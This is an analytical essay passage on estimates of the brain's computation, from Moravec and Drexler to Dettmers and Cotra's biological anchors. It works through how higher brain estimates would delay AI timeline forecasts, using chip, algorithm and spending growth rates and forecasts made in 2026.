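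Moravec's program did only part of the retina's job. The retina also anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, adjusts to huge changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points. Ten images per second may also be too slow. Carlsmith notes that people can't tell separate images apart above that rate but can still see flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second.

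The scaling is just as uncertain. Moravec put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10¹² for the brain. He also described the retina as less than a centimetre square, when its area is about 11 square centimetres. With that area and the thickness he gave, the retina's volume would be about 0.55 cubic centimetres. The brain would then be about 2,700 times as large, and the estimate would fall to about 3 × 10¹². But cortical neurons usually have far more synapses than retinal neurons, so scaling by synapses would raise the estimate again.

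More recent research on the retina points to higher estimates, because some neural networks that predict the activity of retinal neurons use far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors. Carlsmith treats these networks as very weak evidence about the brain as a whole, though he thinks they deserve more study. Like the seven-layer imitation of a cortical neuron, they may also overstate the computation needed, because predicting a cell's recorded activity can take much more computation than doing the cell's job.

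Moravec checked his estimate against chess. By his measure, chess machines reached world-champion level when they had about a thirtieth of human computing power. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used for chess.

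The computation needed to play chess at a high level fell quickly as programs improved. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 played at grandmaster level on a mobile phone while examining fewer than 20,000 per second. A comparison by function can therefore show how much computation is enough with the best program so far, but a better program may need much less.

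### Drexler's comparison

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended Moravec's approach to trained neural networks. He took three tasks that networks did about as well as people and worked out how many FLOP/s each network needed to match human speed. He then guessed what share of the brain's activity a person uses for the same task. Dividing the network's FLOP/s by that share gives an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match the whole brain.

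| Task | FLOP/s for the network | Guessed share of the brain | Implied FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten pictures a second into 1,000 categories | 10¹⁰ | 1/1,000 | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech as someone talks | 10⁹ | 1/1,000 | 10¹² |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1/100 | 10¹³ |

Drexler concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing power. In 2017 a machine like that cost about $150,000.

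The middle column contains most of the uncertainty, because no part of the brain does exactly what these networks do. When a person looks at a picture, information also flows back from higher brain areas, and attention and context affect even the early stages of vision. Drexler thought the share could still be bounded. The visual cortex takes up a substantial part of the brain and uses a lot of its resources to pick out features, so he found it hard to argue that the network's share of early vision was below a thousandth or above a tenth.

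His reasoning makes the highest brain compute estimates difficult to defend. Suppose the brain really does useful work equivalent to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the total from the seven-layer imitation. The picture-sorting network would then match

10¹⁰ / (2 × 10²¹) = 5 × 10⁻¹²

of the brain, which is half of one neuron. It's hard to believe that half a neuron could sort ten pictures a second into 1,000 categories. Most of the operations in the imitation must therefore do nothing for tasks like this one, or the brain must be extremely wasteful at them.

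People who are missing large parts of the brain provide some evidence about how much of it a task needs. Carlsmith cites a study of 71 patients who had half of the brain removed or disconnected to treat severe seizures. The researchers could compare IQ before and after the operation for 53 of them, and in 34 it changed by less than 15 points. A few people are born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. Some of them reportedly have only mildly affected intelligence, while others have severe problems. Carlsmith doubts that leaving out such parts would reduce his estimate of the computation needed even tenfold, because each part probably matters for some human tasks.

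Drexler's comparison is now mainly of historical interest. In 2019 critics could fairly object that a few narrow skills, each in a separate program, don't amount to thought. Since then, single networks have learned to describe pictures, translate, write programs and answer questions about most academic subjects. They also use more operations per sentence than the translation program in his comparison. Hardware has changed too, and a single Nvidia H100 chip, announced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

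### A worked example from 2026

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, so the best examples are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, with 52 billion active at a time. Its mixture-of-experts design has 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, but uses only four of them and one shared expert at each step, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. Drexler compared this design to the brain, which also activates different areas for different tasks.

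A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each one, it multiplies by every active parameter and adds the result to a total, so it needs roughly

2 × 5.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10¹¹ FLOPs per token.

At 100 tokens per second, an assumed but realistic speed, the model would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and equal to the bottom of his range. At the pace of ordinary speech, three or four tokens per second, it would need less than 10¹² FLOP/s. These figures leave out the computation used to refer back to earlier text, which can add a lot when the text is very long.

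Mistral Large 4 is not among the very strongest systems. Mistral claims the highest score among Western open-weight models on one broad index but acknowledges that Chinese models are ahead, and news.at notes that all the published test results come from the company. Still, the model shows that a network that can converse and write programs can take little computation to run.

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, about 100 to 1,000 times the model's number of parameters. Simple Heart's blogger was right to object to treating synapses and parameters as equivalent, but the differences between them don't all favour the brain.

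A network can reuse a parameter in ways that the brain can't reuse a synapse. Mistral's model applies the same weights to every token it reads, whereas a synapse connects two particular neurons at one place in the brain. If the visual system needs an edge detector for each patch of the image, it has to grow each one separately. At 100 tokens per second, the model also uses many of its parameters 100 times a second, while an average synapse may receive one spike per second.

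The gap between parameters and synapses is smaller in storage than in number. At 16 bits each, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 59 terabytes, about 28 times as much. If each synapse stores only one bit, the ratio is about six. The brain also uses some of its synapses to move the body and regulate its organs, and some to compensate for noise that a computer doesn't have.

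A synapse has abilities that a parameter lacks. For instance, it responds differently to rapid bursts of spikes, and it keeps changing throughout life, while a parameter usually stays fixed after training. So we can't use the ratio of synapses to parameters to judge how close a model is to a human mind, or how much larger it would have to be to match one.

### How much work a brain's day would pay for

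Suppose the model writes a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. That takes

10⁶ × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an eight-hour working day uses

8 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs,

which would be enough for the model to write about 300 million tokens. At the price that Mistral lists for output, $2.10 per million tokens, this would cost about $600. The result depends heavily on the brain compute estimate. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain's day would pay for only three million tokens, and at 10¹⁷ it would pay for 30 billion.

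A large allowance is useful because a system often makes many attempts at a hard problem. In December 2024, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, published figures for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 got 75.7 percent right and used 33 million tokens for 100 puzzles. With 1,024 attempts at each, it got 87.5 percent right and used 5.7 billion tokens.

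OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but we can make a rough comparison by assuming that it also used 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. If a person's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, spending five minutes on a puzzle uses 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. o3 would have used about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with six attempts, a tenth as much as the person, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ with 1,024 attempts, roughly 20 times as much as the person.

So a system can meet the test at one level of performance and fail it at a slightly higher one, though the failure may not last long. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at about $12 per puzzle, down from an estimated $4,500 for o3 a year earlier. Price is only an indirect measure of computation, but a fall that large in one year suggests that a better-trained system wouldn't need most of o3's attempts.

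### Mathematics and programming

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best human team solved 11.

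These results are already dated, and the strongest systems of late 2026 do better at mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzles. They are still networks of simple units, so they meet the first half of the test, and none of these tasks requires dendrites, vesicles or CaMKII.

The second half is harder to check, because the companies didn't say how many operations their systems used. Over the nine hours the olympiad allows across two days, a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, enough for a model like Mistral's to generate about 300 million tokens. A system that tried many lines of argument in parallel could have used more than that.

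Contests also make AI systems look more capable than they are. Their problems are short, have clear answers and come with everything needed to solve them. A mathematician or programmer at work often has to decide what the problem is, and may not find out for months whether the answer was good.

### Long tasks

People are still better than AI systems at several things, including long projects, learning from a few examples, learning on the job and physical work. Critics such as Simple Heart's blogger suspect that the systems lack mechanisms the brain has. Others think the systems lack the right training and data. Only the second view implies that engineers can close the gaps without changing what the networks are made of.

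Small errors add up in a long task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that AI agents behave roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means the work a skilled person would do in that time. If an agent succeeds half the time at tasks of length T, its chance of success at a task of length t is then

2^(−t/T).

An agent with a T of ten hours has at least a 99 percent chance of success only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. In the data Ord used, people's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at noticing and correcting their earlier mistakes.

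A critic could cite zebrafish, whose astrocytes make them give up when their actions keep failing. An AI agent that keeps repeating a failed approach seems to need a similar mechanism.

But training alone has already made language models more reliable on long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many steps. They supplied the plan and all the information, so the models only had to carry out the plan. As a model's mistakes accumulated in the text it was working from, it became more likely to make new ones. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not, even though their units were no more complicated.

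The same arithmetic can make such gains valuable. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and at 99.9 percent, about 690. But a long project is much messier than keeping a running total, and an agent that has misunderstood the goal can't recover by getting each step right.

### Learning from few examples

Language models need far more text than children do. A child encounters no more than about 100 million words by adolescence, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on a child-sized amount of language. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Critics can reasonably take this as a sign that the brain has a better learning method, which may depend on machinery inside its cells.

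Other factors explain part of the difference. Children can see and touch what people are talking about, and they inherit a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. Llama 3 also learned facts about far more subjects than any child does. After training, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

Engineers have also had little reason to use text sparingly, because there was so much of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how well they could train models with a small, fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They estimated that changing the training settings and combining several larger models could match a standard method with about a fifth of the data. That helps the case for training, but a factor of five is far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

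The Future of Humanity Institute report was optimistic about this gap, but its reasoning is questionable. Drexler argued that any method with broad human-level abilities would, almost by definition, be able to learn from single examples, so we should expect training to become more efficient. That is a requirement for such a method, and it gives no reason to think that engineers will find one soon.

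A brain-inspired design briefly seemed to offer part of the answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, described a network modeled on the cortex, with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed work. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it solved 40.3 percent of a set of ARC puzzles, a remarkable score for such a small network.

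When ARC Prize researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary network of about the same size, the score hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly, not from the two-module design borrowed from the brain. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, did slightly better with a single network of 7 million parameters and dropped the biological justification. Both networks did only the narrow kind of puzzle they had trained on, so neither is evidence that simple units can learn everything as efficiently as a child.

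### Learning on the job

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a language model usually doesn't, because its parameters stay the same while people use it. It can keep notes, and Mistral Large 4 can process up to a million tokens at once, but reading notes is different from having practised a skill. The model's owners can also train it further on new material, but it may then lose some of what it had learned, because the training changes parameters that the old knowledge depended on.

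This is the critics' best example of a gap that could come from a missing mechanism. The theory of complex synapses gives a specific reason why hidden states would help a network learn without forgetting. Carlsmith said this kind of argument could persuade him to raise his estimate if simple models ran into a problem that a more complex and biologically plausible model solved.

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google tried something similar on language models in *Nested Learning* (2025). They pointed out that the brain changes on many timescales, while a typical language model holds information only in its parameters, which don't change after training, and in the text in front of it, which it soon loses. They built a network called Hope, whose parts update at different rates, and reported better results than standard designs on several tests of language and memory. Hope was small compared with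 commercial models, and nobody knows whether the method would let a large one learn from years of work.

If it does, the critics will have been right that AI was missing something the brain has, but they won't have shown that human-level AI needs much more computation, because Hope copies the principle of fast and slow memory without any of the chemistry. A missing idea can delay AI for years even if it needs few operations once found. This gap therefore supports the understanding version of the objection more than the compute version.

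### Physical skill

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Machines have since become much better at perception, but no robot can yet do the range of physical work an ordinary person can, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen or fixing a leak under a sink.

This pattern fits Dettmers's view that evolution has had time to make the brain extremely efficient at old skills. The brain's computation may be hardest to replace for movement. The cerebellum, which coordinates movement, contains most of the brain's neurons. But it uses only a small share of the brain's energy, which suggests that its share of the computation is smaller than its share of the neurons.

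A simpler explanation is also possible, which is that robots lack training data. The internet contains trillions of words but hardly any records of the forces and movements involved in washing dishes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Its performance improved as the company added homes to the training data. After about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test home itself. This suggests that a shortage of data had been limiting the robot's performance, at least on these chores. The robot still made mistakes, and its tasks were far easier than a plumber's.

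A robot's body can be a limitation too. Human hands have thousands of touch sensors, and most robot hands have few or none. A robot with the brain's computing power and a perfect copy of its software would still be clumsy if it couldn't feel what it was holding.

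## How many years a higher brain estimate adds to a forecast

If human-level AI needs a thousand times as much computation as a forecaster assumed, the date moves back by however long it takes computing to grow a thousandfold. In general,

delay in years = extra orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year.

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year. Doubling every two years gives about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, so a brain estimate three orders of magnitude higher adds about 20 years to a forecast, and one six orders higher adds about 40. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Scaling the smaller ELM neuron up to a whole brain gives a figure roughly three orders of magnitude higher. Scaling up the seven-layer imitation of a neuron gives a figure close to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is six orders higher.

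Kurzweil told Rothstein that a thousandfold error would add only nine years to the forecast, which assumes that computing power doubles about every eleven months. The length of the delay depends as much on that assumption as on the brain's complexity.

### How fast computation grows

Moravec and Kurzweil projected how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu measured this for graphics chips, which do most AI work, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). They found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every two and a half years overall, and about every two years for the chips AI researchers used.

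The computation used to train the largest AI systems has grown much faster, because companies have also bought more chips and run them for longer. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of five, an increase of three orders of magnitude takes 4.3 years, and an increase of six takes 8.6 years.

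In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined gain of about 15 times a year. At that rate, three orders of magnitude take 2.6 years and six take 5.1.

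The factor of 15 is less certain than the factor of five. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only in large models, and that small models improved far more slowly. Nobody knows whether a method that saves computation on predicting text would save as much on whatever human-level AI requires.

### What happens when growth slows

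Growth of five times a year depends on spending that can't keep rising at its current pace. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing about 2.4 times a year. Starting from a $1 billion run, that growth would raise the cost to about $80 billion after five years and $6 trillion after ten.

Power and chips may also be in short supply. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI's researchers judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. They expected electric power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production, which would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

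| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Delay for three orders | Delay for six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms at recent rates | 15 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Chips and spending only | 5 times | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms, with spending flat | 4.2 times | 4.8 years | 9.6 years |
| Chips, with algorithms halving the requirement every three years | 1.8 times | 12 years | 24 years |
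| Chips only, doubling every two years | 1.4 times | 20 years | 40 years |

The delay depends on how fast available computation grows after the original forecast date. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and then learns that it needs a thousand times more computation would move the date to 2032 or 2033 if recent growth continues, to about 2035 if spending stops rising in 2030, and to 2050 if chips are the only thing still improving. A higher brain estimate therefore adds the most years to a forecast whose date falls just before growth slows down.

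Growth could also speed up. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* considers feedback loops in which AI designs better chips, or AI and robots build more of them. Such loops would shorten the delay while they lasted, but each source of progress must eventually plateau, perhaps long before it reaches a physical limit.

### Dettmers's forecast

In 2015 Tim Dettmers published the most complete forecast based on the compute version of the objection. He kept Kurzweil's method but replaced both the estimate of the brain's computing power and the measure of computer performance. He complained that Kurzweil had never updated the 2005 neuroscience he relied on, although later discoveries about dendrites and proteins had raised that estimate by many orders of magnitude.

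Dettmers modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network and took the size of its filter from anatomy. A granule cell in the cerebellum has about four dendrites. He gave each dendrite three branches and allowed five time steps, so the cell's filter has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 entries. For a Purkinje cell, the huge neuron that collects signals from granule cells, he used 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000. He based the five time steps on human vision, because people need about 80 to 200 milliseconds, or 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, to recognise an object reliably. He admitted that no single choice here makes biological sense.

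His total was 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He called this a lower bound, partly because it leaves out learning, glia and electrical synapses.

There are good reasons to think his estimate is too high anyway. He put the number of synapses at about 10 trillion, so his total implies 100 million operations per second for each one, while Kurzweil assumed 200. A convolution uses every input many times as the filter moves across an image, but a synapse stays at one place on one dendrite. The analogy between the two therefore probably counts many multiplications that no neuron does.

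Dettmers also attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, which is hard to reconcile with reports that some people born without one are only mildly affected. He himself wrote that the cerebrum carries out almost all the important functions.

A reader of the post suggested calculating the brain's computing power from its energy use, and Dettmers agreed that this would give a "very good estimate". But with that much energy, Landauer's limit allows at most about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic, which is slightly less than his lower bound.

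For the computer side, he rejected the figures that supercomputer builders advertise. They come from a test called LINPACK, which mostly measures arithmetic. He preferred HPCG, a test that also requires a machine to move a lot of data around. The fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2, managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on it. The gap was

log₂(1.075 × 10²¹ / 0.58 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 21 doublings.

He then tried several rates of growth. At 1.8 years per doubling, the average of the previous 60 years, a supercomputer would reach his figure in 2053. At three years per doubling, the rate at which the links between processors were improving, it would take until 2078. He also gave 2037 as the date under Moore's law, but that date requires a doubling almost every year, while the term usually means a doubling every 18 months to two years.

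Dettmers thought even 2078 might be too early. Training a neural network across many machines requires constantly sharing updated weights, so he expected it to run much less efficiently than HPCG. He also warned that transistors would be only a few atoms across by about 2025. He thought a date after 2100 was quite possible, so he considered a singularity this century unlikely.

### How the forecast has held up

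Dettmers's forecast has done well on his own test, the HPCG benchmark. In June 2025 the American supercomputer El Capitan scored 17.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 30 times Tianhe-2's score. That is about five doublings in ten years. At that rate, all 21 doublings would take until the late 2050s.

But HPCG turned out to be a poor guide to deep learning, the task Dettmers had expected to lag behind. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, each sustaining around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Together they delivered 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 11,000 times the figure Dettmers had started from. That is more than 13 doublings in nine years, or one every eight months.

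Part of the gain came from using less precise numbers. HPCG requires 64-bit arithmetic, but neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer, and chipmakers added circuits that do little besides multiply matrices of such numbers. Using low-precision arithmetic in this comparison is fair, since a brain's weights aren't precise either. Companies also spent far more on chips and the links between them than supercomputer centres ever had.

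Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40 percent efficiency, roughly what Meta achieved, 1.2 million of these chips would reach Dettmers's figure for the brain, about 10²¹ FLOP/s. By 2025, companies were planning sites with several hundred thousand such chips. A single site could plausibly pass Dettmers's figure around 2030, decades before the dates he thought most realistic.

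That machine would cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with Moravec's threshold of $1,000, and if Dettmers is right, it would match the computing power of only one brain. An Nvidia H100 delivers about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rents for around $2 an hour. If the brain also performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, renting its equivalent costs less than the minimum wage, but at 10²¹ it would cost about $2 million an hour. Reducing that to $20 requires a 100,000-fold improvement, which would take about eight years if chips and algorithms both keep improving at recent rates, and 33 years if only chips do. A high brain estimate delays cheap human-level AI more than it delays the first example, because companies can spend more to build the first one sooner but not to make each copy cheaper.

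### What Dettmers argues now

About five years after his post, Dettmers wrote in a LessWrong discussion that he still believed AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which he meant human-level intelligence that doesn't make "silly" mistakes) was physically impossible on classical computers. He thought heat, the speed of light and the size of atoms would leave machines far short of the brain. He saw room for about two more orders of magnitude of improvement, plus one or two from better network designs. But he largely agreed with a friend's much earlier dates if the definition allowed silly mistakes and required only that a system solve problems better than people on average.

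Training runs have since used up most of that room. GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than three orders of magnitude higher.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers reaches the same conclusion without estimating the brain's operations per second. He argues that as transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes much more efficient but fetching numbers from memory doesn't, so memory already fills almost all of a chip's area. He thinks chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from one-time improvements, such as switching from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones.

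He combines this with a general rule that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Cheaper chips used to supply that growth, and without them he expects scaling to continue for only another year or two. He also insists that real AGI must do physical work. Data for training robots is expensive to collect, and he thinks many of the jobs robots can't yet do aren't worth automating.

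In the conversion formula, his 2015 forecast raised the number of orders of magnitude required, while his newer argument lowers the number gained each year. The newer argument is about chips, so it could be right even if synapses are as simple as Kurzweil thought. If computing power stops growing, any remaining shortfall will be permanent.

Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI answered him a week later. He thinks developers greatly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together could yield another order of magnitude, according to the company's *Research POV* (2025). Fu leads Together AI's work on making chips run efficiently, so he knows the subject but also has a product to sell. If a forecast were six orders of magnitude short, a gain of one would still leave it five short.

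Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, writes that AI agents have cut research projects in his field from a year to weeks or sometimes days. He gave one a problem in bioinformatics, a subject he says he knows little about. In two hours it developed what he calls the best heuristic method in the literature and found problems in the data used to compare methods, though the method didn't match the best overall results. Dettmers is reporting on his own software. If agents can speed up research on algorithms in the same way, they will shorten the delays in the table.

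### From brain operations to training compute

Forecasts like Moravec's estimate when a computer could run a mind, assuming that somebody will write the program. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the cost of producing the program. The host of the podcast AXRP (2021) said that her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, "aims to build a probabilistic model".

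According to Carlsmith, estimates of training compute are appealing because they quantify at least part of the software problem. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. The estimates also depend on how much compute a system takes to run, because training means running it many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go against itself.

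Cotra considered six hypotheses, summarised by Epoch AI, about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One bases the estimate on the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. Another uses everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A third bases the network's number of parameters on the size of the human genome.

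The remaining three imagine a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. Its training requirement is

FLOP/s to run it × seconds per training example × number of examples.

They differ in the length of each training example. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, meaning how long the system must run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. That takes about a second when the task is predicting the next word, but it may take months when the task is writing a business plan. A network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs about 10¹⁵ one-second examples takes about 10³¹ FLOP to train. If each example lasts 1,000 seconds, the total rises to about 10³⁴ FLOP.

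A higher brain estimate adds more years than the simple conversion gives, because a larger network also needs more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. If the brain does a thousand times more computation and the network has to grow to match, it also needs about 250 times as many examples. The computation required for training then rises by 5.4 orders of magnitude instead of three. The delay is 4.6 years if available computation grows 15-fold a year, and 36 years if it doubles every two years.

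Cotra assigned a combined 90 percent probability to the six hypotheses and 10 percent to the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected when somebody could afford each amount of computation. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the resulting forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### A lifetime of computation

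The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because 32 years is almost exactly 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying by the brain's FLOP/s gives the total.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times as much |

Grok 4's training run was the largest for which Epoch AI had a public compute estimate in 2025. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so there may well have been larger runs since.

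Google's PaLM passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute in 2022 and wasn't close to human-level AI. A critic can reasonably take that as a sign that the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But it could equally mean that artificial networks learn less efficiently than children, or that evolution equips children at birth with some of what a network has to learn. Cotra expected something like this and gave the lifetime anchor a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, well above the raw total.

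If the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime's computation is 3.3 orders of magnitude more than was used to train Grok 4. If the computation used in training runs grew fivefold each year, it would reach that level in just under five years, or about 2030. That level is several times more than Epoch AI thought the power supply would allow by then, so the early 2030s is more realistic. If only the chips improved, it would take 22 years.

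### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He wrote it as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting with Moravec in 1988.

His main argument is that brains and AI systems work in different ways, so you can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other uses. The amount an AI system needs depends on what researchers know how to do. A new method can cut it by orders of magnitude, and nobody can predict when one will arrive. He also believed, for other reasons, that Cotra's dates were too late.

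Defenders of Cotra's report replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of its anchors. They said Cotra had estimated how much computation would be enough if no better methods appeared, without claiming that AI would arrive through the machine learning of 2020. A breakthrough would only bring the date forward, so on this reading 2052 is a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answered that if it is predictable in general that better methods will appear, a forecaster should expect the estimate to be too late and shouldn't offer it as a central guess.

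Both positions weaken the argument that complex synapses delay human-level AI by raising the compute it needs. If Yudkowsky is right, the forecasters should not have derived a date from the brain, and a critic who corrects their estimate to derive a later date is making the same mistake. If Cotra's defenders are right, finding more computation in synapses raises the amount of compute that would certainly be enough, but it is little evidence about the minimum needed.

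The evolution anchor may not be an upper bound, because it includes only the computation that animals' nervous systems performed. Anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says Cotra was right about a lot, including the importance of scale, and that events have mostly vindicated her assumptions against her critics at the time. But he writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

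One reason is that she expected slow progress in algorithms. For several anchors, she assumed that the computation required would halve only every three years or so, which reduces it by a factor of four between 2020 and 2026. If it had halved every eight months, as Ho estimated, the factor would be about 500, and her forecast would have been off by two orders of magnitude. That error is unrelated to the brain, and it is larger than the factors at issue in several disputes about dendrites.

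### Forecasts made in 2026

Alexander says serious forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. Few of these forecasts use a brain estimate. Tom Davidson's influential model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) did, drawing on Cotra's anchors for the training compute that full automation would require. A higher brain estimate would directly push that model's dates later.

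Many newer forecasts extrapolate the length of task that AI can do. The research group METR measures this by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026 it put the figure at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in a little over a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated a similar pace in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and their forecasts also consider how far AI speeds up AI research. Neither their calculation nor the extrapolation from METR's figure includes a term for synapses.

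Surveys don't contain a brain estimate either, though some respondents may have the brain in mind. Their results depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The corresponding date was 2116 when researchers were asked about automating every occupation.

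The forecasts of 2026 differ in the same way:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder in May.
- Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and a "first general AI system" in October 2032, as of July. The weaker version has to pass a few tests of language, mathematics and video games, while the stronger one must also assemble a model car.
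- The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median of 2050, in a report published in June. Their AGI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and the date assumes that it arrives before 2100.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a looser standard. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* quotes him as saying that "for many tasks" AGI has already arrived. Metaculus's date and the expert panel's are 18 years apart, partly because their definitions differ. Raising the brain estimate by three orders of magnitude would add about as many years to a forecast if computing power doubled only every two years.

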